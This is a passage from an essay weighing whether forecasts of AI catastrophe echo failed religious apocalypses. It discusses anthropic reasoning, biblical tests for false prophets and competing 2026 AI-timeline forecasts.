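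The paper's practical argument is against the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years and climate change about 0.1 per cent. Ember wants effective altruists to put climate change ahead of AI, but still thinks AI is dangerous in the way that any system is if it maximises one thing regardless of the consequences. Ember is 95 per cent confident that the religious likeness exists and should lower people's trust somewhat, but isn't sure by how much.

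The history of AI is now the weakest part of the case against these predictions. Lighthill and the Japanese ministry were disappointed because useful machines came late, which suggests that dangerous machines may also come later but doesn't show that they will be harmless. More recently, forecasters have underestimated progress.

### A belief's origin and its truth

The predictions could be true even if Ember is right about where they came from. (Scholars disagree about whether anyone inherited the pattern.) In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle rejected the theory and thought other scientists liked it because of Genesis. Even if he was right, their reasons for liking it had no bearing on whether the universe had a beginning. In the 1960s radio astronomers found radiation left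 over from the universe's early history, and most of the doubters changed their minds.

People might also describe a real danger in religious terms. Briggs discusses this possibility in a comment on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, the blog Cold Button Issues' reply to his argument. He still calls the likeness "at minimum an exceptional coincidence", but he thinks people have underrated Jason Wagner's explanation. Wagner suggested that the danger from AI is real but so strange that nobody knows how to describe it, so people fall back on the messiah stories they already know.

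True warnings may sound religious too, so a religious pattern counts against a warning only if it is more common in false warnings than in true ones. Suppose that 80 per cent of false alarms about the end of the world sounded like the book of Revelation, and 60 per cent of true ones did. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Someone who thought a warning equally likely to be true or false, and then noticed the resemblance, should raise the chance that it was false from 50 per cent to about 57. That is a small increase in doubt, far short of the near-certainty that a list of failed prophets suggests.

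### What survivors can learn from surviving

The blog's own objection is that people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived. The idea comes from Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who call the effect an "anthropic shadow".

If half of a thousand planets like Earth suffered a great catastrophe, and people survived on only a tenth of those, 550 planets would still be inhabited. Only 50 of them, about 9 per cent, would have a catastrophe in their past. Historians comparing records across the 550 would conclude that catastrophes are rare, although the true rate is one in two. If nobody ever survived a catastrophe, the historians would find none at all.

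It seems to follow that survivors should raise their estimate of the danger. A commenter named Toby doubts this and gives a counterexample. Someone flips a biased coin hundreds of times and, if it ever lands heads, may paint a blue tile red. People whose tile stays blue will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the bias predicts. Yet their best estimate of the bias is still the share of flips that landed heads, because the coin could affect the tile only through those flips. Toby thinks being alive is like having a blue tile, so it adds nothing to what people know from counting past catastrophes. The reply was that people can see a red tile but can't observe their own extinction.

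Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence is evidence. If it is, surviving is some reason to think the world is safe, because people are more likely to survive in a safe world. If existing is only a condition of being able to ask the question, the lack of past catastrophes is no evidence about dangers that leave no survivors.

The answer matters less for predictions about AI than it might seem to. There were no computers in 1500, so it isn't surprising that AI hadn't caused human extinction by then. And most religious prophets didn't predict extinction. If Jesus had returned in October 1844, as the Millerites expected, many people would have witnessed it. 4 Ezra predicts that the dead will be raised, so they would be witnesses too. Survivors can therefore fairly count such prophecies as failures.

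### Choosing the comparison

Most of the failed predictions that sceptics cite were that God would intervene, and it isn't obvious what they have to do with machines. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post about how to answer people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, calls the argument from past failures a "naive extrapolation of a historic trend", though it gives those failures a little weight.

The result of such an extrapolation depends on which cases it includes. If the cases are messianic hopes, all of them have failed. Thelot's first example is Simon bar Giora, whom some people saw as a possible messiah after his victories over the Romans. If the cases are societies that met strangers with much better weapons, the outcomes were far worse for those societies, as they were for the Incas. If the cases are forecasts of what computers would be able to do, some came true later than predicted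 and others earlier.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) considers a more relevant group, predictions that technology is about to destroy civilisation. The essay accepts that each prediction's reasoning should be judged separately. But it suggests that a common process is behind them, because there have been so many and they have spread in such similar ways. Yudkowsky's early belief that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010 belongs in this group and counts against him. Warnings of nuclear war belong in it too, but few people think the absence of such a war shows that those warnings were foolish.

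Studying failed prophets can also make a scholar too quick to dismiss new warnings. Arc's *Against Climate Grief* describes how studying people who were wrong about the apocalypse "lulled" its writer "into a false sense of complacency" about the climate. The complacency ended when climate scientists and the head of the United Nations began to sound alarmed as well.

The failed religious predictions share a method as well as a form. Calculating the date of the end from numbers in the book of Daniel has no connection to what will happen, so the failure of those predictions doesn't count against a similar one made by another method. A commenter on *The AI messiah* defended the people who work on AI risk in this way, saying that they think for longer, check their confidence and invite criticism, and so reason better than "most millenarians". But William Miller, whose calculations persuaded the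 Millerites, also believed he had been careful. Outsiders therefore need to know whether a group's beliefs change when the evidence does, because the group's opinion of its own methods isn't enough.

### People who would believe it anyway

A better version of the sceptical argument is that if believers' culture would lead them to expect an AI apocalypse whatever machines could do, their expectation is poor evidence that one is coming. A smoke alarm that rings every night is similarly uninformative, although the house may still be on fire.

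This version supports only a modest conclusion, that listeners should stop counting how many eminent people are worried and look at their reasons instead. It doesn't depend on every past prophecy having failed, or on treating a belief as false because of its origin. If the reasons are good, how the believers came to their belief no longer matters.

To make this version work, a sceptic would have to show that these people would have believed much the same thing if the evidence had been different, for example if progress in AI had stopped in 2015. A likeness to Revelation isn't enough to show that. Proof that the pattern was inherited isn't enough either, since a person can learn a pattern in childhood and give it up when the facts don't fit. The sceptic would also have to show it for the people whose opinions carry most weight. Hinton is a difficult case for the sceptic because he worked on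 neural networks for decades and became alarmed only at 75, after seeing what the new models could do. The test applies equally to people who dismiss the warnings, since someone who would call AI harmless whatever it did is no better as a source.

Forecasters who publish dates make a partial test possible. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario "AI 2027", revises its forecasts several times a year. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restated a promise to update "in both directions". One milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

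Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on measurements of the longest coding task an AI can complete, and nobody knew how long that task had to be before the AI could replace engineers.

People who would believe the same thing whatever happened don't usually publish the faults in their own methods. But both of these updates moved the dates earlier, as did a third in November, so they don't show how the group would respond to a long run of disappointing results. The dates also concern when AI will become capable, not whether it will kill anyone, so a forecaster could revise them every three months without reconsidering whether AI will kill people. Many biblical scholars suspect that the book of Daniel contains a similar revision, in which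 somebody may have added the 1,335 days after the 1,290 had passed and kept the predicted ending.

### The biblical tests for a false prophet

Geraci does not argue that the predictions are true or false, which fits his evidence about what the books say and who reads them.

Lagerkvist and colleagues come closer to the question at the end of their article. Prophets in the Hebrew Bible contradicted one another, and people's lives could depend on knowing whom to believe. Drawing on the biblical scholar Joseph Blenkinsopp, the article gives three signs of a false prophet: he speaks for the wrong god, speaks for the right god without having been sent, or predicts something that doesn't happen.

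Two of these signs concern authority, which the article has already granted its speakers because they know about AI. That leaves only the outcome to judge by, so "true AI prophets will be revealed only once their predictions come true. Or not." The test of authority does seem too easy to pass. Hinton and Kurzweil both know a great deal about AI but expect very different things from it, so their knowledge can't show which of them to believe.

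Judging a prediction by its outcome has its own problems. If a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it. A prediction can also fail because people listened to it. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, its people repented, and God spared the city. Judged by the outcome alone, Jonah was a false prophet. In the book of Jeremiah, when priests and other prophets wanted Jeremiah put to death for predicting the ruin of Jerusalem, some elders recalled that Micah had once predicted the same thing. The king had listened to Micah and the disaster hadn't come, but the elders didn't hold that against Micah.

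Jeremiah also applied the test unequally. When the prophet Hananiah promised that God would break Babylon's power within two years, Jeremiah answered that prophets had always foretold war and famine, but that no one could know God had sent a prophet of peace until peace came. By that rule, Kurzweil's optimistic predictions need more proof than Hinton's warnings.

Many modern warnings are also probabilities, which one outcome can't refute. Hubinger's estimate of more than ten per cent could still be right if humanity survives the decade. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can check such a figure against how often it occurs. Forecasters can build a record only on smaller questions, such as what AI will be able to do by a given year.

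### Two readings of the same progress

Ancient authors also told their readers what to watch for. In 4 Ezra, the angel says that before the end the sun will shine at night and blood will drip from wood. Those readers couldn't measure how near the end was, but AI systems already exist, and people who disagree about them can test the same systems.

On 10 November 2026, two groups published opposing accounts of the state of AI. One of them, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

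From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now think a company will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers with machines in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Because they think companies aren't on track to align such systems, they want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially.

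Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has improved fast, and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI. An AI might speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster way to test it.

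Kapoor and colleagues notice, as Torres did, that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both believe a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a similar point, that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI as something like a separate species. This criticism doesn't depend on whether religious ideas about the apocalypse influenced anyone in the industry.

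Events can show which group is closer to the truth. If expert reviewers begin to accept papers by AI agents, Kapoor and colleagues will have lost some of their evidence. If AI companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the date. But these tests concern how capable AI becomes and how quickly it changes society. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone also depends on its goals, so a person could accept every date in the November forecast and still expect it to be harmless.
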